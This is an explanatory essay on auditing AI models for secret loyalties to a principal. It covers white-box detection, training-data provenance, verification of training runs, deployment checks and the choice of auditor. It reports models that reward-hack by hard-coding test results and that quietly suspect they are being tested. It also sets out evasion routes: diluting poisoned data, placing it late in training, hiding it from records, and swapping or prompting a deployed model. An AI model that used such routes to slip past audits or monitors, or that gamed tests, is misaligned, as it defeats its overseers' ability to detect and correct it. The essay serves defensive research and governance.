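Matched-control testing only measures what a model does, so it misses any loyalty that stays inactive throughout the audit. In a white-box audit, the auditor also examines the model's weights or internal activity, where a loyalty might leave traces even when it doesn't affect the model's behavior. But finding the principal's name inside a model is weak evidence of a loyalty, because every large model contains a great deal of information about presidents and chief executives.

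### Knowing about someone and serving them

The auditor wants to know whether the model gives one actor a special role in deciding what to do. Any capable model that is asked which tariff would help a certain governor will work out the governor's interests to answer. A model loyal to the governor would also do this when a user asked which supplier to hire, and would let those interests affect its recommendation.

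In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), one test model refused to tell a user which gender it assumed they were, while its internal activity strongly indicated "female". This is good evidence that the model had the information and withheld it. An auditor who found the governor's name in the same way would know that the model was representing the governor, but not whether this affected its answer.

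To find that out, the auditor has to change the internal activity and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can already strengthen or weaken a concept inside a model, as Marks and colleagues did with reward-model errors. Suppose an auditor strengthens the concept "this helps the governor" while a model compares two bids, and recommendations for the bid from the governor's ally rise from 50% to 70%. Doing the same for a second governor and that governor's ally raises them from 50% to 53%. The first governor's special role is then:

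(70 − 50) − (53 − 50) = 17 percentage points

The subtraction removes the effect that any governor would have had. Researchers don't yet seem to have run this test on a loyal model. Most white-box methods address the easier problem of finding a name, a subject or a sign of misbehaviour.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is about the simplest of these methods. It is a list of numbers, w, of the same length as the list h that describes the model's internal activity at one token. The auditor multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

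score = w · h

A high probe score suggests that the property the probe was built to detect is present. Researchers usually build the probe by comparing examples that have the property with examples that don't, but an auditor looking for an unknown loyalty has no examples of it.

In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic got around this with the company's sleeper agents, the models that wrote insecure code or hateful replies after a trigger. They took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed it with "yes" in one copy and "no" in another, and used the difference in the model's internal activity as the probe. They needed no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the behaviour scores higher than one that doesn't, compared with 50% for guessing. The method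 worked for several base models, triggers and training methods, and for both behaviours.

An auditor still needs the trigger to use such a probe, because a compromised model scores like a clean one until it is about to misbehave. The probe is therefore more useful to a developer who runs it on real conversations, where somebody will eventually supply the trigger.

False alarms are a bigger problem there. A probe with an AUROC of 99% could catch 95% of the bad cases and wrongly flag 5% of the good ones. If the model were disloyal to the user in one conversation in 10,000, only about one flag in 500 would be correct. The sleeper-agent probes may have done better, but we can't tell from the AUROC alone.

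The sleeper agents may also have been unusually easy to detect. Their training divided all prompts into two kinds, and MacDiarmid's team found that this distinction was clear in the models' internal activity. A model that slants its advice a little whenever its principal's interests come up may not divide prompts so sharply. The yes-or-no question also relies on the model representing slanted advice as dangerous, which a loyal model may not do.

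Later work has extended probes to misbehaviour that nobody planted. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task properly. The researchers found a clear internal signal of reward hacking and used it to detect the behaviour in real time. But unlike reward hacking, loyalties aren't common enough for researchers to collect examples. The nearest equivalent for a loyalty is 2vane's classifier, which perfectly separated small loyal models from clean ones but couldn't detect loyalty to a principal it hadn't been trained on.

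### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's internal activity even when it reads about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They gave 10,000 pieces of ordinary text to a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they recorded the activity halfway through the network and averaged the difference:

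δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

They then interpreted δ in two main ways. A technique called Patchscope inserts δ into the model as it processes an unrelated prompt, and records which words become likely to come next. Steering adds δ to the activity at every token while the model answers ordinary requests, which exaggerates what fine-tuning taught. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning on number sequences alone. Patchscope produced the word "cat", and when the steered model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

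An AI agent based on GPT-5 received these results for 33 fine-tuned models. It had no access to the training data and no hints about the subject, but it could send five prompts to both versions of each model. Another model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5, giving a 2 for identifying the broad subject and higher grades for identifying details.

| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Models whose broad subject it identified | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
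|---|---|---|---|
| Activity differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activity differences | None | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent identified the cat-preferring model without prompting it. This is encouraging for detecting subliminal learning, because a model's internals can evidently reveal a preference that nobody could find by reading the number sequences it was trained on.

The "before" model can be an earlier version than the one immediately before the suspect training. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two small models, using the raw pretrained version of each as the starting point. The difference then included the effects of the developer's assistant training as well as the narrow fine-tuning, but the agent did about as well.

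Minder and colleagues see this success partly as a warning about relying on narrowly trained test models. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time, whatever it is reading. To check this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activity that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the earlier model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting unrelated text, as one would expect from overfitting. Ordinary chat fine-tuning, which covers a mixture of subjects, left little or no readable trace. A method that works on narrowly trained test models may therefore do much worse on a commercial one.

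### Diluting the poison

An attacker who hides poisoned examples among ordinary ones adds variety to the training data, which weakens this trace. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web documents to a fixed set of 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding just 4,000 made the trace substantially weaker, and when they added 40,000, no agent's average score was above 2.

In one small Llama model, adding 4,000 documents was enough to reduce the trace to the level of a model without the narrow training, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models lost much less of what they had been taught. In at least some models, then, an attacker can dilute the training data to hide the training more than it weakens the training's effect.

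Minder's trace faded as the share of narrow examples fell, even though their number stayed the same. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so diluting the poisoned data could weaken the trace without disabling the backdoor. An equal mixture is 50% narrow data, whereas 250 poisoned conversations among 60,000 genuine ones are only 0.4%. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger implanted still activated in most suitable conversations at a poison fraction of 3.125%, but they ran no white-box test on those models. I expect a plain before-and-after comparison would show very little.

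The method might work better as a first step when the loyalty is less diluted. It looks for a constant shift, so it could miss the rule about which users activate the loyalty but still reveal the politician's name. That would help, because questioning Lamerton and Roger's models failed to expose the loyalty until the auditor knew the name.

A developer could also try to recover a faint trace by fine-tuning the same starting model twice, once with a suspect batch of data and once without it. Comparing the two resulting models would remove most of the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. 2vane's loyal and clean models differed in much this way, but nobody has shown that the comparison works for a few hundred examples in a large commercial dataset.

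### Recovering an unknown trigger

If a loyalty depends on a password, an auditor with access to the model's weights can search for that password. The auditor picks a suspicious output, starts with a few random tokens, and calculates which single-token replacement would most increase the probability of that output. The auditor then makes that replacement and repeats the calculation. The search requires this kind of guidance because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ different three-token passwords, too many to test one by one.

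This search requires a good guess about the output. It can also find strings that the attacker never planted, as happened in the experiments on image classifiers. Odd strings can make clean models misbehave too, so the auditor would want to try any string on a clean version of the model before calling it a trigger.

When a loyalty responds to a kind of user, there is no password to find, and it works better to have the model write the user's messages. An agent built by Sheshadri and colleagues discovered one model's favouritism towards Anthropic researchers this way, and none of their white-box tools helped. The technique worked even on a version that had learned from example conversations, although that version was trained to produce only the assistant's messages.

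### Translating internal activity into text

A probe tests for one thing that the auditor chose beforehand. Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in sentences, so they may reveal something the auditor didn't think to look for. But that activity consists of lists of numbers, and nobody knows what a given list represents, so researchers can't simply train these tools on correct descriptions.

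Fraser-Taliente and colleagues solved this with two copies of the audited model. The first turns the internal activity h into a written explanation, and the second tries to rebuild h from the explanation alone. Training rewards both for reducing the error:

error = average of |h − rebuilt h|²

An explanation that leaves out something important makes the original activity, h, harder to rebuild. After training, the rebuilt activity accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in h. The two copies could in principle have developed a private code, but paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly.

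This tool let some agents win the 2025 auditing game without any training data. Its explanations sometimes included the fictional Oxford study even when the prompt was a generic question about hidden goals. The result depended on which part of the network the researchers examined. Explanations from a translator trained on activity about two-thirds of the way through the network included some of the odd habits but not the reward model behind them.

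The tool can also show that a model suspects it is being tested, even when the model doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 tokens from each of many transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the explanations indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it. An auditor could use this to discount good behaviour in an unconvincing test. But on an evaluation that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the explanations indicated suspicion less often than the model expressed it openly, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. Sampling so few tokens would miss a brief thought about a principal just as easily.

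Explanations also contain false statements. For text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. This is a problem for an auditor looking for a loyalty, because an explanation is more likely to be right about a theme such as "a politician's interests" than about a detail such as the politician's name. These error rates also cover only claims about the text the model was reading, and claims about the model's aims are much harder to check.

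One way to check an explanation of a model's internal activity is to edit it and see whether the model's output changes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into internal activity, and added the difference to the model. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time. An auditor could similarly replace one politician with another in an explanation and see whether the model's advice changed, which would come close to testing whether the politician has a special role in that advice.

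A related tool looks for the concepts a model uses partway through its reasoning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that an improved version finds these concepts more reliably, but they present the work as preliminary. If a governor's name appeared among them when a model chose between two suppliers, an auditor would have good reason to investigate.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic already uses translation tools in monitors for its deployed models, but that his team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for such tools is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

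In the same update, the team moves away from its old goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made by December 2025. A complete explanation could in principle have shown that a model contained no loyalty. Current tools can find evidence of a loyalty, but finding none doesn't rule one out.

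### White-box tools in a benchmark

Sheshadri and colleagues used their 56 models to make the broadest comparison of these tools so far. Their agent could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in some investigations it could also use one of five white-box tools. These included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

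The white-box tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from written documents and received the lighter secrecy training. They raised the agent's success rate on these models from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9%. The rate hardly changed for models that had learned from example conversations. On models with the heavier secrecy training, the white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate by three to four percentage points. The best black-box tools did better overall than the white-box tools.

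A tool can make an agent perform worse by giving it false leads. Steering the models towards honesty cut the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. In other cases the agent had useful evidence but failed to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

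Some investigations were much more successful. With chat alone, the agent found one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised the number of successes to 8, and the model that answers questions about internal activity raised it to 14. Two black-box tools raised it to 15.

These results don't settle how well white-box tools would detect a real loyalty. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might interpret the same evidence better. None of the five tools compared a model with its earlier version, the method that worked so well for Minder. The collection does include a loyalty, the subtle preference for Russia's interests, but the researchers used that behaviour while adjusting the tools, so it isn't a test of how they would perform on an unfamiliar one. And because every model had a hidden behaviour, the benchmark can't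 measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model.

### Working without a clean earlier version

Whether an auditor can use these methods depends largely on what the developer hands over.

| Method | Access needed | Is a clean earlier version needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe built from general questions | Internal activity | No |
| Classifier trained on loyal and clean models | Internal activity of both | Yes, with nearly identical training |
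| Before-and-after comparison | Internal activity of both versions | Yes, but the pretrained version may do |
| Search for a password | Weights | Not for the search, but useful for checking the result |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Control over the prompt format | No |
| Translation into text | Weights, and enough computing power to train two more copies | No |

An outside auditor who has only the finished model cannot make the before-and-after comparison. Another company's model cannot replace the missing earlier version, because the same position in the list of numbers means something different in each model, so subtracting one list from the other would produce a meaningless result. Developers of open models often publish the pretrained version as well, which outsiders can compare with the finished one.

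The auditor also loses a way to distinguish what fine-tuning added from what was already there. If a translation tool keeps mentioning a famous chief executive, the cause may be poisoned data or the thousands of articles about that person in the pretraining data. Comparing the chief executive with equally famous people helps, but each person is written about differently, so a difference between them may not come from poisoning.

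Even an auditor who has an earlier version of the model can't assume that it is clean. In the coup argument, a loyal model passes its loyalty on to its successors. If both versions carry the loyalty, subtracting one from the other removes it from the comparison. A dishonest developer could also hand over an already loyal model and call it clean.

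## How could an auditor know that the data shown are the data used?

An insider who can add 250 poisoned conversations to a fine-tuning set can probably also leave them out of the files that auditors receive. The auditors would then search 60,000 genuine conversations and correctly report that the files are clean. To rule this out, they need evidence that the files match the data used in the training run, and that this run produced the model people use.

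### Davidson's three situations

In his January 2026 note for Forethought, Davidson describes three situations an AI company might be in, which he calls Plans A, B and C. The company audits its finished model in all three, but a clean result means less in each successive one. The last column of the table lists what an auditor could conclude.

| Situation | What the company does besides auditing | What a clean audit supports |
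|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way and prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model or its prompt | The auditor had access to everything that went into the deployed model and recognised no poison |
| Plan B | Prevents swaps, but doesn't track the data | The deployed model passed the tests, but unrecorded data may have shaped it |
| Plan C | Neither | Some model passed the tests, and it may not be the one people use |

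Davidson guessed that frontier companies were in Plan C at the time, but he gave no evidence about any particular company. If he was right, an attacker could have swapped in a loyal copy. Better detection methods can't help with that, so he would give only about 5% of new research effort to Plan C, compared with 55% to Plan B and 40% to Plan A. He doubts Plan B will be enough in the long run, but he thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, because AI will have sped up the engineering.

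Even Plan A doesn't guarantee a model without secret loyalties. Davidson asks whether an attacker with access to a half-trained model could fine-tune a copy to be loyal, measure how its weights had changed, and then search for innocent-looking data that would change the original's weights in the same way. Complete records would include those data, but an auditor might see nothing wrong with them.

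### What the records should contain

A provenance record shows where each training example came from, who added it and when the developer used it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing web addresses and dates for scraped text, and the name of the model that wrote each synthetic example. They also want a log of every filter and edit, storage that nobody can overwrite, and a rule that no one may change a dataset alone.

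These measures work only if the insider doesn't write the record. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype in which engineers submit their data and model to a platform, which trains the model and issues a signed list of fingerprints for the data and the trained model. An engineer can't leave a file off the list if the platform trained on it. So far the prototype handles only simple prediction tasks on tables and images.

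### Committing to a dataset

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix the contents of a dataset without revealing them. For the 60,000 conversations it would work like this:

1. The developer runs each conversation through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string, its fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one.
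2. The developer joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one fingerprint remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last fingerprint is its root.
3. Before training starts, the developer lodges the root and the number of records with somebody the insider can't influence.
4. Months later, an auditor asks for conversation 31,407. The developer hands it over with the 16 other fingerprints needed to recompute the root. If the result matches the lodged root, the conversation was in the dataset in exactly that form.

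The commitment exposes records altered after it was made, but not training data that was left out of it. Suppose the 250 poisoned conversations were in the dataset when the developer lodged the root, and the insider replaces them with harmless ones when an audit is announced. Every replacement will fail the check. But if the insider kept the poisoned conversations in a separate file and fed that file to the training program, the root covers only the 60,000 genuine conversations, and every record the auditor requests will pass.

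### Checking the data against the weights

To find unrecorded data, the auditor has to check whether the recorded data could have produced the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed that developers hand over a training transcript containing the data, the code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

One method uses the dataset's fingerprints to set both the model's random starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one record changes both, so a dishonest developer can't easily finish training and then construct an innocent dataset that would have led to the same final weights.

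They also found that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. They measured this as:

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the training example

In experiments with GPT-2, a small model, memorisation of a training example was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, and then faded. An auditor can therefore test whether each checkpoint fits the data claimed for it. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

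The memorisation test catches a developer who claims to have used data that it didn't use. It can't catch one who used extra data, because the auditor doesn't know which extra examples to test. For that, Choi and colleagues re-run parts of the training. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint:

error = (distance between the re-run result and the claimed checkpoint) / (average distance the two runs moved)

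The researchers' method exposed a segment of training to which they had added 5% undeclared computer code. They acknowledge, however, that it would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments and can't yet detect inserted backdoors, so it could easily miss a planted loyalty.

### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments, one of which was altered, and the auditor re-runs 100 chosen at random. The auditor has a one in ten chance of picking the altered segment. The odds improve quickly if the insider altered more:

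| Altered segments out of 1,000 | Chance that 100 random re-runs include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | More than 99% |

With 60 conversations in each segment, an insider could fit all 250 poisoned ones into five segments by replacing the genuine conversations there. Scattering them at random would affect about 220 segments, so the auditor would almost certainly re-run some of those. But most of the affected segments would contain only one or two poisoned conversations, and the auditor might not notice the difference they made.

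Even an honest re-run of training doesn't exactly match the original. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training by replaying it, explains that different chips and software can do the same arithmetic in a different order and round it differently. The auditor therefore has to tolerate small errors, and could miss scattered poison if its effects are just as small. Concentrated poison produces a larger error, but in fewer places.

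Developers can remove this noise by forcing the hardware to do everything in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2%. A re-run should then match exactly, so an auditor who checked a segment would detect even one unrecorded conversation in it.

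An auditor could also re-run the final training segments every time and choose the rest at random. Souly and colleagues found that clean data mostly erased a backdoor when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, so an insider has reason to put the poison near the end.

The insider mustn't know the random choices in advance. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) bases them on a number that doesn't exist until the developer has committed to the checkpoints, such as the fingerprint of the next block in a blockchain. In tests on networks with at most 500,000 parameters, re-running segments of the training could distinguish an honest run from a fabricated one that copied genuine training statistics, such as the size of each update. Checking the statistics alone could not.

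If the fine-tuning set is small, the auditor may be able to re-run the whole stage instead of a sample of it. Because 60,000 conversations are very little text compared with pretraining data, this would take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the model. The auditor would need the starting weights and similar hardware. This looks like the best available check on an insider who poisoned one fine-tuning stage, although it assumes that the starting weights are clean.

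### Recording every update

Another approach is to record the training as it happens. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that writes a signed entry for every update to the weights. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the update. It also depends on the previous entry, so nobody can remove one later without being detected. An auditor can look for data fingerprints that don't belong to the declared dataset, and the system re-runs a random 1% of updates to catch false entries.

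The system was tested on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the main large-model tests, it lengthened training by at most 19%. It caught nearly every attack that used enough undeclared data to poison a model, including additions that the 2023 memorisation method had missed.

Those detection rates assume that the attacker spreads the undeclared data evenly through the run. If each update uses 64 conversations, 250 poisoned ones fit into four updates. Re-running a random 1% of updates would then catch at least one of the four only about 4% of the time. The faster version of the system also relies on a disguised program running on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge the program's output, but an insider who controls those computers would have a strong motive to forge it.

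Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a developer who produces all the evidence could invent a consistent record of training that never took place. They propose that an auditor install a device to record traffic between the computers during training. The developer would later have to match the recorded traffic. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest measuring a data centre's power use and checking whether the declared work accounts for it.

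Power measurements are suited to detecting undeclared projects that occupy thousands of chips for months. Fine-tuning a loyal copy of a model on a few hundred conversations might occupy a few chips for less than a day, which power measurements would probably miss. Access logs and restrictions on who can copy the weights are probably more useful for a job that small.

### Storage, secrets and personal data

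Sixty million tokens of text take up only a few hundred megabytes, but the weights need far more storage. Banerjee and Aarne warn that saving a model's full state at every step would create a major storage bottleneck. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, one copy of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 100 steps need 81 terabytes. They propose keeping only the most recent steps and recreating older ones from occasional checkpoints.

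Re-running also requires access to the weights, data and code, which companies guard closely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing it in a data centre that both sides trust. The auditor's programs could examine everything there, and only the verdict would need to leave.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a committed dataset produced a committed model without showing either. An earlier estimate was that proving a large training run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a new design could reduce the developer's extra cost during training to between 2% and 10%, not counting the cost of the proofs, and that a working prototype could be ready in about three years. They haven't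 built it yet, and 13 research problems remain.

Proofs that need less computation establish less. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to an authorised dataset without proving every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) skips the training history and proves how a committed model performs on text the auditor chooses, which does not show whether unrecorded data were used. A proof that hides the dataset also doesn't help an auditor who needs to read it, because a person, or a dataset monitor running in a secure data centre, still has to check the data for poison.

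Fingerprints can reveal personal data. Anyone who sees the fingerprint of a short message can guess likely messages and hash them until one matches, so the developer should add a secret random string to each record before hashing it. Users may also ask the developer to delete their chats. The fingerprints can stay, but nobody can then read those chats or re-run the segments that used them. An insider could therefore disguise poisoned conversations as user chats and have them deleted after training, so an auditor should ask how many records are missing and which segments used them.

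### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the developer can't commit to the whole dataset beforehand because the model writes its answers during training. The method of Choi and colleagues therefore doesn't apply, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this case to future work. This is a serious gap, since developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, and an insider could implant a loyalty by changing scores without adding any text.

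A developer could still commit to the prompts and the scoring program in advance, then log each batch of answers with its scores and the model version that wrote it. An auditor could re-score a random sample to check for changed scores. This works well for automatic scoring, but not for human ratings, which nobody can recompute.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

All this evidence concerns the model the auditor examined. If an attacker later swaps in another model, even complete evidence becomes irrelevant.

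As a basic defence, the auditor records a fingerprint of the approved weights, and the company regularly checks that the weights on its servers match it. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that several people approve each deployment. Companies often compress a model before offering it to customers, which changes the fingerprint, so the auditor needs to approve the compressed version too.

A compromised server could report the approved fingerprint while running something else, so Banerjee and Aarne would prefer the hardware to enforce the check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 chip already has a built-in secret key and can give outsiders signed evidence about its software. The same survey says methods for proving how a model was trained still need research, so companies could probably prevent swaps sooner than they could prove what data they used.

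*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a particular answer came from a committed model. One such system takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, so an auditor could use it only for occasional spot checks. Comparing the deployed model's answers with the audited model's would take much less computation, but a copy with a secret loyalty could give the same answers to nearly every question.

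The checks also have to cover the company's internal models, because in the coup argument those models train their successors. They have to cover the system prompt, or standing instructions, as well, because an insider could add the password that activates a secret loyalty there without changing the fingerprint of the weights.

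## Who would carry out these audits, and what do current rules require?

Whoever audits the training records must be independent of whoever planted the loyalty. This is easy to arrange when the culprit is a junior engineer. It is much harder when the loyalty is to the head of the company, who can choose the auditor, decide what the auditor sees and dismiss anyone who objects. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider company leaders the greatest danger, so audits need to work against them as well as against junior staff.

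### What researchers have proposed

In their paper for Forethought, the three researchers ask AI companies to give auditors comprehensive access to a model's internals and training data. Ideally, auditors would also see the training code, the code that generated the data, the history of changes to that code, and other logs. Planting a loyalty may take unusual techniques, which auditors could spot much more easily with these details. The researchers would prefer independent outside auditors. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, its own team could also audit the model, with more access than the outsiders have.

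They also want to make loyalties harder to plant. Different teams would control different stages of development, several people would review all the code, and the company would train its AI systems to refuse to help anyone plant a loyalty. These rules would apply to senior executives too. A team of testers would try to plant a loyalty under realistic conditions, to see whether the security measures and the audit stop them. If the company sometimes gave the auditors a model with no planted loyalty, it would also learn how often they report one that isn't there, which the auditing games couldn't measure.

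Kwon and colleagues similarly recommend "zero-trust" control of the training process, under which rank alone doesn't entitle anyone to access. They also want companies' internal safety audits to include tests for loyalty to particular principals. They urge governments to fund better detection methods now and to get their testing tools from a source independent of the model's developer.

A safety monitor is usually a model too, so someone could poison it. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment by Bowers and colleagues (2026) in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier used as a safeguard. The poisoning weakened the classifier so little overall that testers trying to break it could have missed the change. An auditor who borrows a dataset monitor from the company under audit therefore risks using a poisoned one.

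Both groups want governments to buy AI from several companies. Forethought adds that those companies' products must rely on models from different developers, a condition that a procurement office could easily overlook. If three drone manufacturers all use the same AI company's models to design and pilot their drones, buying from all three offers no protection against a secret loyalty in those models.

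### When the chief executive is the principal

A rule that two people must approve every change to a dataset will stop most engineers from implanting a secret loyalty, but a chief executive can demand an exemption or replace the second approver. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that a leader could remove many of their safeguards, but they expect this to be harder once the safeguards are established and take up little of researchers' time. They also think many leaders would attempt a coup only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards could prevent most attempts.

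That seems right as long as people still run the company. An executive who wants an exemption has to ask someone for it, and that person may tell others. This protection weakens as AI systems replace the staff, which is the starting point of the coup argument. It would then depend on models trained to refuse, but an executive could use a copy without that training. Forethought's paper acknowledges that any fine-tuning could produce such a copy, and that technical staff fine-tune models frequently.

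Audits have a similar weakness if the executive controls them. The fallback arrangement, which gives the company's own team full access and outsiders limited access, suits this case particularly badly because the people reading the training data would report to the executive under suspicion. The outsiders could only question the model, and in Lamerton and Roger's experiments, questioning exposed nothing until the auditor knew the politician's name.

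Buying from several suppliers is the most robust of these proposals because it doesn't require the suspected company's cooperation. It limits what one company's secretly loyal model can do, though it doesn't detect the loyalty. It also requires several companies to have comparable models, and Banerjee expects one company to get too far ahead for that.

### Four possible auditors

No auditor combines full access with independence from everyone who might want a loyal model.

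| Auditor | What it could examine | Who could put pressure on it | Whose interests it might serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Potentially all data, code, logs and weights | The company's leaders, who employ it | The leaders' |
| Hired firm | Whatever the contract allows | The client, who pays and may hire someone else next year | The client's, or another client's |
| Government institute | Whatever the law or an agreement allows | Ministers or the head of state | The government's |
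| The public | Published documents and the released model | Nobody in particular | Those of any group that organises a campaign |

An internal team is the best choice for catching a loyalty implanted by a lone insider, because it knows the company's systems and can inspect anything without negotiating access. It is the worst choice if the chief executive is responsible, unless it can take its findings to someone the executive doesn't control.

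Companies in finance and cybersecurity usually hire outside firms to audit them, and the weaknesses of this arrangement are well known. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, imagines a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. Such an audit could miss a secret loyalty, since a firm hired to examine defences against hackers could do excellent work without ever opening the fine-tuning data. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships beforehand, explain their methods and submit to independent review. She runs a firm that sells accredited audits and would benefit from such rules, but her example is still sound.

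Few firms have all the skills needed. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while traditional auditors know how to test internal controls and evidence. An audit for secret loyalties needs both, because the audit team must recognise a strange cluster of training conversations and establish that the developer handed over the right files.

A government institute doesn't depend on the AI company for fees and could have legal powers to demand data. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list heads of state among the likely coup plotters, and a government that wanted models loyal to itself would control the inspector. An institute that knows which loyalties escape detection also has a good idea of how to build one. The researchers therefore want information to go to several parties at once, including legislators from every major party, independent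 auditors and many of the company's own employees.

An American institute might be good at finding a model's loyalty to China or to a chief executive, but a foreign customer such as a French ministry would have little reason to trust its judgment about whether a model is loyal to the United States.

Members of the public have less access to a model than any other group that might audit it, but there are far more of them. Within days of Grok 4's release, users noticed it searching for Musk's opinions. They needed no special permission because the model displayed its searches. Millions of people asking ordinary questions will cover situations that no audit team would think of. They are much less likely to find a loyalty that appears only when someone enters a password, and they can't see whether a slant came from the training data.

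### The White House accord

In the United States, the main commitment to outside audits is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

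1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The first layer covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems they shouldn't. Mascellino's account doesn't mention secret loyalties, though "alignment" is broad enough to include them. It also doesn't mention any right for auditors to examine fine-tuning data. Auditors assess the company's controls, so they could approve a procedure for screening training data without reading any of the data. If a company has no control against tampering by its own executives, the auditor may have nothing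 to assess for that risk.

The board committee is the only layer of oversight above the chief executive, so it is the most relevant one when the chief executive is the suspect. Its independence offers less protection at a company whose founder controls the voting shares and can replace the directors.

Originally the accord had no dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the six companies agreed in early December to these:

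| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Set the company's own minimum standards for these safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first contracts may determine what auditors can see before anyone has decided what they should check. A company that takes secret loyalties seriously could use the January standards to require a named source for every fine-tuning record and to let the auditor choose which records to inspect.

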